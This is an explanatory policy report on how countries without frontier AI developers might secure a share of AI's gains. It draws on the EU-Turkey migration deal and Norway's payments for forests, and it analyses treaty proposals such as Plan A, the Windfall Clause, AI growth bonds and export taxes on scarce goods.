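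Sea arrivals in Greece fell to 3,650 in April 2016, according to the UN refugee agency. That was 98% below the October 2015 peak, 94% below February 2016, and 73% below April 2015. Anyone paying Turkey by results would have had to choose one of these baselines, and the October and February ones overstate the deal's effect. Arrivals had already dropped by 73% between October and February. Then, less than two weeks before the agreement took effect, Balkan countries closed their borders to most migrants, which gave people less reason to cross to Greece. The monthly figures can't separate the effect of the closures from that of the deal. Still, arrivals stayed below 4,000 in every remaining month of 2016, even in summer when the seas were calm, which suggests that Turkish enforcement mattered.

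The European Court of Auditors reported in 2018 that the EU's money had helped refugees in Turkey but could have achieved more for its cost. Even the best audits, like this one, did not assess how much border control the EU had bought, and the EU had in any case sent most of the money through aid projects and agencies. Turkey's government complained that payment was slow, and the EU never granted visa-free travel, saying that Turkey had not met all the conditions.

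Turkey kept its leverage, though, because it was selling a service it could stop at any time. In February 2020 it announced that it would no longer hold back people heading for Europe, and thousands gathered at the Greek land border. Greece kept them out, and Turkey soon moved them away, but the next year the EU proposed another €3 billion. In the two-year game, this means the harm Turkey could still do never fell to zero, so Europe went on paying. A state paid for ongoing restraint is therefore in a better position than one that permanently gives up a capability.

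Some of the traffic moved to the land border between Turkey and Greece, where arrivals rose from about 3,800 in 2016 to 18,000 in 2018. That was still far fewer than the 857,000 people who had come by sea in 2015. The sea route from North Africa to Italy was busier in 2016 than the year before, but most people using it were from African countries and had not previously been crossing from Turkey.

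### Payments for standing forests

Norway offered Guyana up to $250 million for keeping deforestation low from 2010 to 2015. Guyana had been clearing only about 0.03% of its forest a year, so a baseline set at its past rate would have earned it almost nothing. The two governments instead chose 0.275%, midway between Guyana's rate and an average for developing countries. Payments shrank if clearing rose above 0.056% and stopped at 0.1%. A baseline set this way avoids rewarding only countries with a bad record, as payments tied to past smuggling would.

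The most careful estimate of the effect comes from Anand Roopsind, Brent Sohngen and Jodi Brandt (2019). They used other countries whose tree loss had followed a similar path before the deal to estimate what would have happened without the money. Tree loss was 35% lower than that estimate, which avoided 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, but it rose when the payments ended.

The deal valued a tonne of avoided carbon dioxide at $5, but the generous baseline made the cost higher. If Norway paid the full $250 million, each tonne that the researchers credit to the scheme cost about $19.50. Guyana's government also complained that money moved too slowly to projects from the fund run by the World Bank.

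Brazil's deal was larger. In 2008 Norway pledged up to $1 billion to the Amazon Fund, with payments tied to how far deforestation fell below its 1996 to 2005 average of about 19,500 square kilometres a year. But clearing had already fallen from 27,772 square kilometres in 2004 to 12,911 in 2008, a third below that average, before the fund had done anything. Brazil had achieved this through satellite monitoring, more policing and other measures of its own. Norway's money can't have caused that early fall, though it may have helped to keep those policies popular.

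In 2019 President Bolsonaro's administration dissolved the committees that ran the fund, and Norway stopped paying. Annual forest clearing, which had been rising slowly since 2012, reached 13,038 square kilometres in 2021. President Lula revived the fund on taking office in 2023, and by 2024 clearing had fallen to 6,288 square kilometres. Paying for measured results protected Norway's budget, but the prospect of losing the money did not deter Bolsonaro, who disliked the policy.

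Each forest deal measured clearing inside a single area. Roopsind and his colleagues say that clearing displaced to neighbouring countries is hard to measure, and suggest that a single regional scheme could reduce it. Such a scheme would be similar to signing up several transit states at once.

### Making the promise hold

Payment in advance protects the state but leaves the payer without leverage. Splitting the deal into ten small steps reduces the risk for both, since at each step the state spends $3 million and the payer hands over $6 million. But once both sides know which step is last, the payer has no reason to pay for it, so the state has no reason to take it, and the same reasoning then applies to the step before. Forethought adds that fixed terms may start a race for the strongest position at renewal, since whoever is ahead by then will get better terms.

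Putting hardware on the recipient's soil is the remedy that Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, develops in most detail in *Cut Off*. He wants American allies to offer companies cheap power for data centres in return for contracts guaranteeing access to the best models. If a company broke its contract, the host could cut the power, leaving the company with an expensive building full of idle chips. If Washington ordered the company to break the contract, Washington would face angry lobbying from the American technology industry.

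The chips are worth less as security as they age. If $1 billion of chips lose value evenly over five years, a company that abandons them after three years loses $400 million, and after five it loses nothing. The host needs new chips to maintain the guarantee, and the supplier's government can refuse to license them. Chips also need software updates from the manufacturer, and the developer holds the model. A host that seized the building could run freely downloadable models for a while, but it wouldn't get the next frontier model.

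Companies can also back out before they build anything. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Leicht says that OpenAI dropped its part of a British data-centre project, citing copyright rules and energy prices, and partly withdrew from one in Norway. He still prefers contracts with companies, because governments can reopen a deal over an unrelated dispute. The American government, for example, brought food standards into its technology talks with Britain.

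A company's promise still depends on what its government allows. In 2026 American officials ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its Claude Fable 5 model, and Anthropic disabled it for everyone because it could not quickly tell who was covered, TRT World reported. Leicht calls this case a red herring because American customers lost the model too, so a promise of equal access would not have been broken. That is true of the contract, but a ministry that had built its tax system on the model would still have lost access to it.

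Davidson's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, goes much further. It suggests that allies could demand kill switches on data centres in the United States, to use if Washington withdrew their access. It is hard to imagine Washington agreeing, and Davidson describes the idea as one for a much later stage.

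**Escrow**, where a third party holds the payment until the state has done its part, works for a fixed sum. It does not work for a share of future AI profits because, as Forethought points out, nobody can deposit wealth they don't yet have. With escrow, the payer can't save money by simply failing to pay, but it can still get its deposit back by claiming that the state cheated. Somebody has to judge that claim, and the evidence may be as disputed as it was for North Korea's uranium programme. The deposit also has to be in a country that the payer can't pressure.

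**Shares in AI companies** have an unusual merit because they gain value in the same future in which the recipient loses leverage. If the payer gives a transit state $60 million of shares and AI companies grow tenfold in value, the state has $600 million, whether or not its port still matters. Under Forethought's plan, governments would buy stakes worth billions or even trillions of dollars in return for guaranteed access, which only rich states could do.

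Shares still depend on the laws of the country where the company is based, and its government can tax them heavily or freeze them, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian reserves in 2022. A small stake gives no control over who gets access to a model. The owner may also sell too early, as a finance minister facing an election might. When Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state property in the 1990s, most people sold them almost immediately for very little money, according to Forethought, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

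**Mutual dependence** means that breaking a deal hurts both sides. The early members of what became the European Union merged functions such as trade policy partly for this reason. Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow relied on something similar. Each side could observe the other's weapons, and one treaty limited missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable. Forethought concludes that such arrangements require that each side can see what the other is doing and that no single act of cheating is decisive. South Korea has some of this protection because its memory chips are hard to replace quickly. A transit state has much less, because a paying country can often use another port.

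### Does waiting weaken a country's hand?

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht says he believes that countries without frontier AI companies are losing their leverage and should strike their bargains soon. He assumes that AI will keep improving and that American developers will take most of the gains. He argues that access to the best models will narrow because computing power is scarce, developers fear misuse and copying, and Washington has started to intervene. When Anthropic gave selected organisations its Mythos model in April 2026, the first list had no company or government from outside the United States, and American officials objected when Anthropic wanted to extend the list.

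A lead of a few months could then grow, because firms with the best models would improve their products faster and AI developers would use those models to build the next generation. Other countries would still export goods such as machinery and suits, but giving those up would hurt the United States far less than losing American AI would hurt them. Washington might therefore be able to safely ignore a promise later that it has good reason to keep today.

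There may be only a few years left, according to an episode of the podcast High Variance with Leicht. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht guesses that a group of allied democracies could build their own frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, and that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion. He thinks they probably won't do it, and would rather they tried trading data centres for access first.

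Bargaining theory gives him some support. Forethought imagines two powers that each hold 10 units of resources. One will eventually have 10,000 and the other 1, but neither knows which. If each cares about proportional changes, so that going from 10 to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000, an even chance of winning is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer a deal that gave them 5,000 each. A side with more than about a 92% chance of winning would refuse an even split, and at 99% it would want more than 9,000 units. An early bargain therefore gives the eventual loser far more, provided the winner keeps to it, which is the commitment problem again.

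Several replies challenge Leicht's premises. Companies that produce a general-purpose technology often keep only a small part of its value, as Forethought's plan notes, and competition between AI developers could push their prices down. Much of the rest would go to whoever owns the factories, skills and customer relationships that AI needs, most of which are outside the United States. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that the most realistic opening is in physical and industrial AI, because middle powers, the rich and emerging economies below the United States and China, are already strong in manufacturing. Leicht partly agrees. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), he and Ball are quite hopeful that middle powers can lead in adapting AI to their governments and economies.

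Leicht's interviewer, Tom Reed, asked why falling behind would be so bad when most countries are doing fine even though the United States already outmatches them. Leicht conceded that Europeans might keep getting richer in absolute terms, but he worries that the gap could grow so wide that they couldn't refuse a demand for a military base or a natural resource. That is a real danger if his assumptions about the pace of AI hold, but it is very different from the everyday question of whether a payment will arrive.

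Some countries' leverage may be growing. *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways*, by Marks, lists governments that have learned to use their minerals as leverage. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel and forced investors to process it there, and the Democratic Republic of Congo renegotiated its cobalt terms with China. Both did this without AI. Leicht writes mainly about advanced economies with strategic assets, and he says that low- and middle-income countries usually have few to misuse. Bargaining early is most useful to a country like the Netherlands, which has chip-making equipment. A poor country without minerals or a port has little leverage to lose, and would do better to take cash whenever someone offers it.

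Transit states don't fit Leicht's pattern either. As AI chips become more powerful, keeping each one away from a rival is worth more, so a state on a smuggling route could demand a higher price for some years. It would lose that leverage if China made enough good chips itself, so a series of short contracts at rising prices is safer for it than a promise of one large payment at the end.

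## Treaties and funds that would share AI's proceeds

A country with no smuggling route to close can still offer to join a treaty. If the leading AI powers agreed to limit dangerous systems, a developer could escape the limits by moving to a country that had not joined. The leading powers might therefore share some of AI's proceeds with other governments that agree to join.

### Benefits as an inducement

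Earlier writing mostly justified sharing AI's proceeds as a way to help poor countries and workers who lose their jobs. In *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024), Michel Justen supports that aim but also asks what the United States could get in exchange. He cites the Marshall Plan as a precedent. The United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion after the Second World War and gained allies, customers and a more stable continent. Britain, already one of Europe's richer countries, received the largest share.

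Justen thinks benefits could help build a coalition whose members regulate AI at home and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. The benefits would make up for what members lose by following the rules, an idea he takes from Cullen O'Keefe's proposal *Chips for Peace*. Benefits could also protect the American lead in AI, giving the United States time to work on safety without being overtaken. For example, Washington might give a competitor AI models that are useful mainly for defence in return for credible promises to stop some high-risk development and not to steal American models.

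He sorts the possible benefits into four groups. Money and resources include aid, power grids, disaster insurance and payments set as a percentage of an index of AI profits. Access to AI covers models and the computing power to run them. Security benefits include missile defences and American military protection. The last group is a role in governing AI, such as a place on the bodies that test new models or debate their ethics.

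The supplier can adjust AI access finely. It could offer a narrow model for healthcare, or a general one that is one to three generations old. It could limit how fast the model runs, monitor what people ask it, or provide chips that can run existing models but not train new ones. Each restriction protects the supplier's lead, but most also make the offer less valuable to the recipient country.

Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing, which makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the giver. Unmonitored access to the best models, or a real vote on how to use them, would count as power-sharing. The distinction is blurry, because a very large payment that the giver can't take back also confers power. He thinks the United States should still consider power-sharing for the hardest bargains. China, for example, would be unlikely to give up its own advanced AI programme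 for benefits that the United States could withdraw once it was far enough ahead.

This distinction between benefits and power is bad for most countries. Benefits, by definition, leave a recipient about as weak as before. A country that wants control over its own technology is asking for power, and only a state with something large to give up, such as an advanced AI programme, is in a good position to demand it.

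### What Plan A offers other countries

The most detailed plan for such an agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres, which delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040.

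The group's announcement of the plan does not mention benefits for third countries. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, describes them in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In his account, the two powers eventually bring in other countries as observers with little real voting power. These countries get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of future AI wealth in return for following the rules. Alexander doesn't say how large the share would be. He calls the arrangement "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI.

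To raise the money, governments would cap the growth of compute so that their economies no more than doubled each year, and let companies trade permits under the cap. The proceeds would pay for a citizens' dividend. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, discussed this part of the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

The permits are valuable because the cap makes compute scarce. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 to buy and install and earns its owner $100,000 over its life. Without a cap, companies would keep adding chips until the last one earned little more than it cost. With a cap, a company would pay up to $70,000 for permission to install one more, so a million permits could raise up to $70 billion. A treaty could pay other countries by giving them permits to sell, and 1% of the permits would be worth up to $700 million.

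The dividend, though, seems to be meant for Americans. It starts at $25,000 per person a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, in dollars adjusted for falling prices. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes it as something America pays out of its own growth. The cost also suggests that it is for Americans. Paying $25,000 to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $8.5 trillion, while paying it to 8 billion people would cost $200 trillion. That is far more than the world's current annual output of about $120 trillion, although the scenario assumes that output will have grown enormously by then.

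According to a footnote in the scenario, quoted in a reader's comment on the announcement, the average human's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, partly because of the dividend. But the average could rise that much even if most of the gains went to two countries. If the United States gave away 1% of its first-year dividend, that would be $85 billion, or about $120 for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty.

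Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts both the 50% growth the plan projects for 2032 and that permit revenue alone could pay for a much larger welfare state, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI. Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening.

Kokotajlo also suggests building some data centres in third countries, partly so that they could be attacked with less risk of starting a world war than if they were on the rival's soil. If the deal broke down, each side would want to destroy the compute that the other had built since signing, so that neither could race ahead. American data centres might go in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. The host would gain construction work, taxes and electricity sales. Kyle Corbitt, one of the critics whom thezvi quotes, can't see Canadian voters accepting such a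 site. thezvi thinks they might if the economics worked out.

Critics also object that Plan A contains only half a deal. It has a lot of detail on inspecting data centres and destroying chips, but almost none on how governments would settle disagreements. In the scenario, governments ban a training method if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, has a set procedure for disputes between members. The team behind the plan replies that it debated how much structure to impose, that openness about research would already be an improvement, and that it would welcome a better design.

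The gap matters even more for sharing money than for safety. The plan assigns nobody to decide how large a country's share should be, and a country with little influence would have nowhere to appeal if its share never came.

### Access in return for restraint

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a stricter treaty. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries with significant power or leverage over AI.

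To attract other members, Scher and colleagues suggest benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions as a stronger tool. They do not quantify the benefits. Access could still be useful to a country with few chips, because the treaty would let people keep using current AI systems, and the country could run them on other members' machines.

The treaty would also restrict poorer members. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover a modest university cluster as well as the giant data centres of American companies.

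Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped developing more advanced AI, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. That gives both countries a strong reason to recruit others that could build advanced AI themselves, but much less reason to pay a country that couldn't, unless a developer might move there.

The Secure Chips Agreement would also reward members with access to chips, though at the market price. It is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises members help with peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides some of that help through a technical cooperation programme, which supports work such as cancer treatment and crop research. The agency asks its members for voluntary contributions of a little under €100 million a year for the programme, or less than €1 million for each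 of the roughly 150 recipient countries.

### The Windfall Clause

A company can also promise to share its profits without waiting for a treaty. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding commitment by an AI company to give away part of any extraordinarily large future profits. They set the profit thresholds as shares of world output, so the thresholds would rise as the world economy grew.

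Their illustrative schedule works like income tax bands. A company gives away none of its profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%. If world output is $120 trillion, the thresholds are $120 billion, $1.2 trillion and $12 trillion.

Suppose a company makes $2 trillion in profit in a year. It would give nothing from the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1,080 billion ($10.8 billion), and 20% of the remaining $800 billion ($160 billion). The total is $170.8 billion, or 8.5% of its profits. That would be about $21 for each person in the world, or about $244 for each person in extreme poverty if only they received it.

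Profits on the scale companies have earned so far would raise very little. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $100 billion in 2024 and would have paid nothing. Saudi Aramco earned $161 billion in 2022, one of the largest annual profits any company has reported, and would have paid roughly $0.6 billion.

This makes the clause cheap to sign. If a company thinks it has a 1% chance of earning $2 trillion in a given year, its expected cost is about $1.7 billion. In return, it might win goodwill from governments and employees, and perhaps make harsher taxes less likely.

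The thresholds also mean that the clause would raise much less if several companies split the profits. If five companies earned $400 billion each instead of one earning $2 trillion, each would pay $2.8 billion and the total would fall from $170.8 billion to $14 billion. Competition would probably also lower prices, so users would gain some of what the fund lost, but mainly those who use a lot of AI.

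A single company could reduce its payment almost as much by spending more. If the $2 trillion company put an extra $1 trillion into research, its profit would drop below the second threshold and it would owe only $8.8 billion. A charge on revenue or compute would be harder to avoid, but unprofitable companies would also have to pay it.

The clause decides how much a company gives, but somebody still has to receive the money and pay it out. The Windfall Trust, a non-profit, argues for a new institution to do this. It supports a global dividend in *The Missing Institution*, arguing that countries with leading AI companies may capture most of the value, while those that rely on cheap labour or remittances struggle. Even $1 a day for 8 billion people would cost about $2.9 trillion a year, 17 times the payment from the $2 trillion company. A worldwide dividend would therefore need either extraordinary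 profits or much higher rates.

### Growth bonds

Bonds could share AI's gains without relying on generosity. An AI growth bond would be a loan to a government or company that paid more interest if AI made the economy grow faster. Suppose an AI-rich country sells a bond that pays 1% a year, plus half a percentage point for every point of economic growth above 3%. If ordinary bonds pay 4%, the growth bond would pay more than they do only when growth exceeds 9%.

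| Growth in the AI-rich country | Interest on $1 billion of growth bonds | Compared with ordinary bonds |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $10 million | −$30 million |
| 9% | $40 million | No difference |
| 15% | $70 million | +$30 million |
| 50% | $245 million | +$205 million |

These bonds would act as insurance for a poor country that held them. The country would give up $30 million in a normal year and collect a large sum if AI transformed the issuer's economy. The bonds would help most if AI also cut the poor country's exports. But countries need savings to buy bonds, and those with the most to fear from AI often have very little. A donor could solve this by giving them the bonds.

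Governments have issued similar securities before and have had disputes over the growth figures. Argentina gave investors GDP-linked securities when it restructured its debt in 2005. In 2023 a London court ruled that it had underpaid them after changing how it calculated growth, and awarded them about €1.3 billion. An AI growth bond would need an agreed growth measure that the issuer could not alter alone.

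### What companies and governments have promised

OpenAI, the company that came closest to a windfall clause, has since changed its terms. When it began taking outside investment in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the non-profit that controlled it. In October 2025 the company replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

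The foundation could receive more money under the new terms than under the old, because it owns a large stake even if profits never become extraordinary. Its first commitment is to spend $25 billion on health and making society resilient to AI. People in poor countries may benefit from new medicines, but no foreign government has a claim on the money.

Anthropic published a framework in 2026 for helping American workers who lose their jobs to AI, including accounts that would give people a stake in AI companies. According to the Windfall Trust, the company has not promised to share its own equity with the public. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their personal wealth, but they can choose the recipients.

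Governments have promised much smaller amounts. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, France, several foundations and some companies launched Current AI, a partnership that funds open data and AI for public purposes. It started with $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. Later that year the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a Global Fund for AI to build skills and computing capacity in developing countries. He set an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions, and was still appealing for the money in February 2026. Neither fund entitles a country to a share of what AI earns.

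### How existing treaties share proceeds

States have tried to share the proceeds of new industries before, and three of their agreements are particularly relevant. Each uses a different rule.

**The seabed.** The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the international seabed the common heritage of mankind. Companies need a contract from the International Seabed Authority to mine there, and the authority must share the benefits fairly, with particular attention to developing countries. The original terms also obliged miners to sell their technology to developing countries. Industrial countries objected, and a 1994 agreement dropped that obligation before any mining had begun.

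The authority has issued about 30 exploration contracts but has not yet agreed on rules for commercial mining, so it has paid out no royalties. Its members have discussed a royalty that starts at 2% of the value of the metal and rises to 6%. If a mine produced $1 billion of metal a year, the top rate would raise $60 million a year. Split equally among the authority's 170 or so members, that would be about $350,000 each.

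The convention has a second rule that suits AI better, because it sets the rate in advance. A country that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from its coast pays nothing for the first five years of production, which lets the company recover its investment. The country then pays 1% of the value in the sixth year, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth, where it stays. For a field that produces $2 billion a year, the payments would start at $20 million, reach $140 million, and total $560 million over the first 12 years. No country has made a payment yet, because no such field is in production.

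**Genetic resources.** The Nagoya Protocol, which came into force in 2014, covers plants, animals and microbes that companies use to develop products. A company or researcher must get the providing country's consent and negotiate terms for sharing any benefits. The amounts are set in separate contracts, many of them confidential, so there is no reliable total. One of the best-known deals covers rooibos, a South African plant used for tea. In 2019 the industry agreed to pay the Khoi and San peoples, whose knowledge of the plant it had relied on, 1.5% of the price farmers receive. The first payment, in 2022, was 12.2 million rand, or about $700,000.

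Scientists can now often work from a published genetic sequence without collecting the plant, so they can avoid negotiating with anyone. Governments responded in February 2025 with the Cali Fund, which asks large companies that profit from such data to voluntarily contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. A company with $2 billion of profit and $10 billion of revenue would be asked for $20 million based on profit or $10 million based on revenue. The first contribution, in late 2025, was $1,000 from a start-up called TierraViva AI. A country that wanted a share of AI profits because its citizens' writing had trained the models would face the same problem, since developers can copy the text without the country's permission.

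**Pandemic products.** Under the Pandemic Agreement, which World Health Organization (WHO) members adopted in May 2025, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produced them. At least half of that share would be free, and the rest would be offered at affordable prices.

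An annex on access and benefit-sharing will set out the details, and countries can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex. They had aimed to finish it in May 2026, but early that year they still disagreed about how firmly to bind manufacturers. The WHO's older arrangement for influenza shows that a narrower deal can work. Since 2012, flu vaccine makers and other companies that use the WHO's flu laboratory network have been required to pay a combined $28 million a year, about half the cost of running the network. They have paid more than $250 million in total.

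| | Seabed | Genetic resources | Pandemic products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the amount | All members together | Each provider and user, by contract | The agreement, as a share of production |
| When sharing starts | When mining does | When a user signs a contract | When the WHO declares a pandemic emergency |
| Paid so far | No royalties | Small sums, with no reliable total | Nothing under the new agreement; over $250 million for influenza |
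| Main obstacle | No mining rules yet | Users can avoid signing | Annex unfinished in early 2026 |

The influenza scheme is the best of these models. Companies need its laboratory network every year and pay a known sum for it, whereas the seabed and pandemic rules depend on events that may be decades away. An AI equivalent would charge developers for something they use constantly, such as access to a shared testing body or to a group of countries' markets.

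Taking a share of production, as in the Pandemic Agreement, would also suit AI. Accountants can shrink a company's reported profits, but the hours of compute a data centre sells are harder to hide. If developers reserved 1% of their computing time for poorer countries, the contribution would grow with the industry, and nobody would need to agree on what counts as a windfall.

The United States is outside all three agreements. It has never ratified the law of the sea convention or joined the biodiversity treaty behind the Nagoya Protocol, and it left the WHO in January 2026. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. Within days, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit through its American subsidiary, bypassing the authority that would have collected royalties for other countries.

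An AI fund would face a bigger version of this problem, because most AI compute is in the United States. Other governments can't make American companies contribute to a fund the United States hasn't joined, but they can tax what crosses their borders.

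## Taxing the goods and services that AI-rich economies buy

AI-rich economies will want more copper, holidays and other goods and services whose supply AI cannot increase. Countries that sell these can charge more for them, and their governments can tax the sales if foreign buyers cannot easily replace them.

Much of the gain would arrive without a tax. For modest changes, a rough rule is:

price rise ≈ extra demand ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

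If AI-rich economies buy 40% of the world's copper and a 50% rise in their incomes makes them want 50% more of it, world demand rises by 20% at the old price. In the first few years, mines can't expand much and factories can't redesign their products, so the elasticities of supply and demand might be 0.2 and 0.3, and the price rises by about 40%. After 15 years of new mines and substitutes, the elasticities might be 1.5 and 0.5, and the price is only 10% above its original level. An export tax can add to the exporting country's gains from higher prices or move them from mine owners to the treasury.

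### What could stay scarce

In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *What remains scarce after AGI?* (2026), two economists discussed which things will hold their value after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly any work a person can. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, suggested the "relational sector", his term for goods and services that people value partly because a person is involved. For example, much of a doctor's paperwork could disappear while patients still pay to hear a diagnosis from a person.

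Imas described an experiment in which people paid real money for an art print. They valued a one-off print far more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the human-made print lost much of its value, but the number of copies didn't affect the value of the AI print. People seem to pay for a connection with a particular maker, so a workshop that exports thousands of identical carved bowls may earn little extra from having people make them.

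Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, expects rich people to keep spending most of their money on things machines make. In his example, a Mongolian centuries ago might have predicted that automation would give people all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted, and that they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible. If Trammell is right, even a huge rise in foreign incomes could do little for countries that sell human company.

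Minerals are the most obvious candidate for an export tax because AI cannot create ore, though it may help to find deposits or design products that need less of it. Energy is a similar candidate. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and expects their consumption to more than double by 2030. Even then, data centres would use too little to enrich most energy exporters, who would also need AI-rich economies to burn more fuel for everything else.

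**Land** is scarce but can't be shipped. Governments can tax foreigners who buy it. Singapore charges them 60% of the price of a home, but a rate that high mostly deters them. The podcast's speakers doubted that housing land would be a main source of wealth after AGI, because much of its value comes from being near other people.

Taiwan and South Korea already earn a great deal from specialised components. But the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, so it can already charge the price that earns it the most profit. A Dutch export tax would therefore come largely out of ASML's profits.

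Tourism is well suited to taxation because the customer comes to the country and pays there. But according to *What can poor countries sell in the AI age*, small islands lose more than half of every tourist dollar to leakage, money that goes abroad to pay for things such as imported food and foreign-owned hotels. The economies that tourism has made rich are mostly microstates. Hotels also struggle to raise output per worker, since luxury resorts advertise how many staff they have for each guest.

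An entry fee avoids the leakage. Rwanda charges foreign visitors $1,500 for a permit to see mountain gorillas, while Uganda charges $800. If Rwanda sold about 96 permits every day of the year, it would collect roughly $53 million, or under $4 for each of its 14 million people. Bhutan charged tourists $200 a day after the pandemic, then halved the fee in 2023 to attract more visitors.

Care and other personal services are the hardest for a worker's home country to tax, because the worker usually has to live where the customer does. A Filipino nurse in California pays income tax there, and the Philippines gains mainly from the money she sends home.

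### Where the idea comes from

Proposals to tax sales to AI-rich economies as a way to share AI's benefits are hard to find. When Imas and Trammell discussed what India or Nigeria should do, they talked mainly about buying shares and training workers. Nikhil Dominic considers the same countries in *More Answers to the Dwarkesh AI Essay Competition* and expects that middle-income countries could end up manufacturing and low-income countries mining while Americans live on an AI dividend (Dominic). He proposes that each country have its own AI model that pays its citizens when they use it, which might make mining and factory work well paid.

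The underlying economic ideas are much older. In the 1840s the British economist Robert Torrens argued that a country could use tariffs to improve its terms of trade. A century later the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch argued that the prices of poor countries' raw materials tended to fall relative to those of rich countries' factory goods. In 1974 the UN General Assembly called for a New International Economic Order, which included a role for associations of countries that produce the same commodity.

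*Tax the Exemptions* makes the closest recent proposal, though it concerns tariffs rather than AI. It recommends that Brazil tax exports of the goods that the United States has exempted from its tariffs. Brazilian manufactures face American tariffs of 37.5%, and steel and aluminium up to 50%, but the exemptions cover most of what Americans buy from Brazil. Washington exempted goods that American buyers would struggle to replace, so Brazil can use the list to identify exports on which foreigners would bear the tax. Retaliating with an import tariff would instead make Brazilian consumers pay.

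An export tax stretches the meaning of benefit-sharing, because the recipient country imposes it on its own and the people who pay it have not agreed to share anything. It still fits the broad definition that Dennis and colleagues use, because a government is deliberately obtaining more of the income from AI than its country would have received through the market.

### Who would pay

Under the incidence rule, buyers bear 80% of a tax if the supply elasticity is 2 and the demand elasticity is 0.5. But the demand elasticity must be the one for the taxing country's own exports, and buyers can usually switch to rival exporters, which raises that elasticity and reduces the share of the tax they bear.

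Suppose the world buys 100 units of a mineral, world demand has an elasticity of 0.5 and rivals' supply has an elasticity of 1. If a country that sells 10 units raises the price by 1%, buyers cut their purchases by 0.5 units and rivals, who sell the other 90, supply 0.9 more. The country loses 1.4 of its 10 units, or 14%, so the demand for its exports has an elasticity of 14. If its own supply elasticity is 2, buyers bear 2 ÷ (2 + 14), or 12.5%, of a tax on those exports.

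If the country instead sells 70 of the 100 units, a 1% price rise reduces its sales by 0.8 units, or 1.14%, so buyers would bear about 64% of a tax. They would bear the full 80% only if every seller in the world charged the tax.

Scarcity can shift the burden of the tax from buyers to mines. When mines cannot expand, their supply elasticity might be 0.1, and buyers would bear only a sixth of the tax even if every country charged it. Of a $10 tax, $8.33 would come out of the mines' income. The exporting country could still gain if foreigners own the mines. With 80% foreign ownership, foreign shareholders would bear $6.67 of that loss. But those shareholders may not live in AI-rich economies, and they will take the tax into account when deciding whether to build another mine.

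Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, by contrast recommends lower taxes in his essay for *Blog prize winners* (Pannu, Erdil and Li). He expects that after full automation a country's income will depend on its natural resources, its capital and how efficiently it uses both. He thinks capital will go wherever investors feel safe, so he wants governments to cut or abolish taxes on capital gains and company profits and to reassure investors that nobody will seize their assets. He doesn't discuss export taxes, but a sudden one would worry the same investors. A low export tax announced before anyone builds a mine is a reasonable compromise.

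### How high the tax could go

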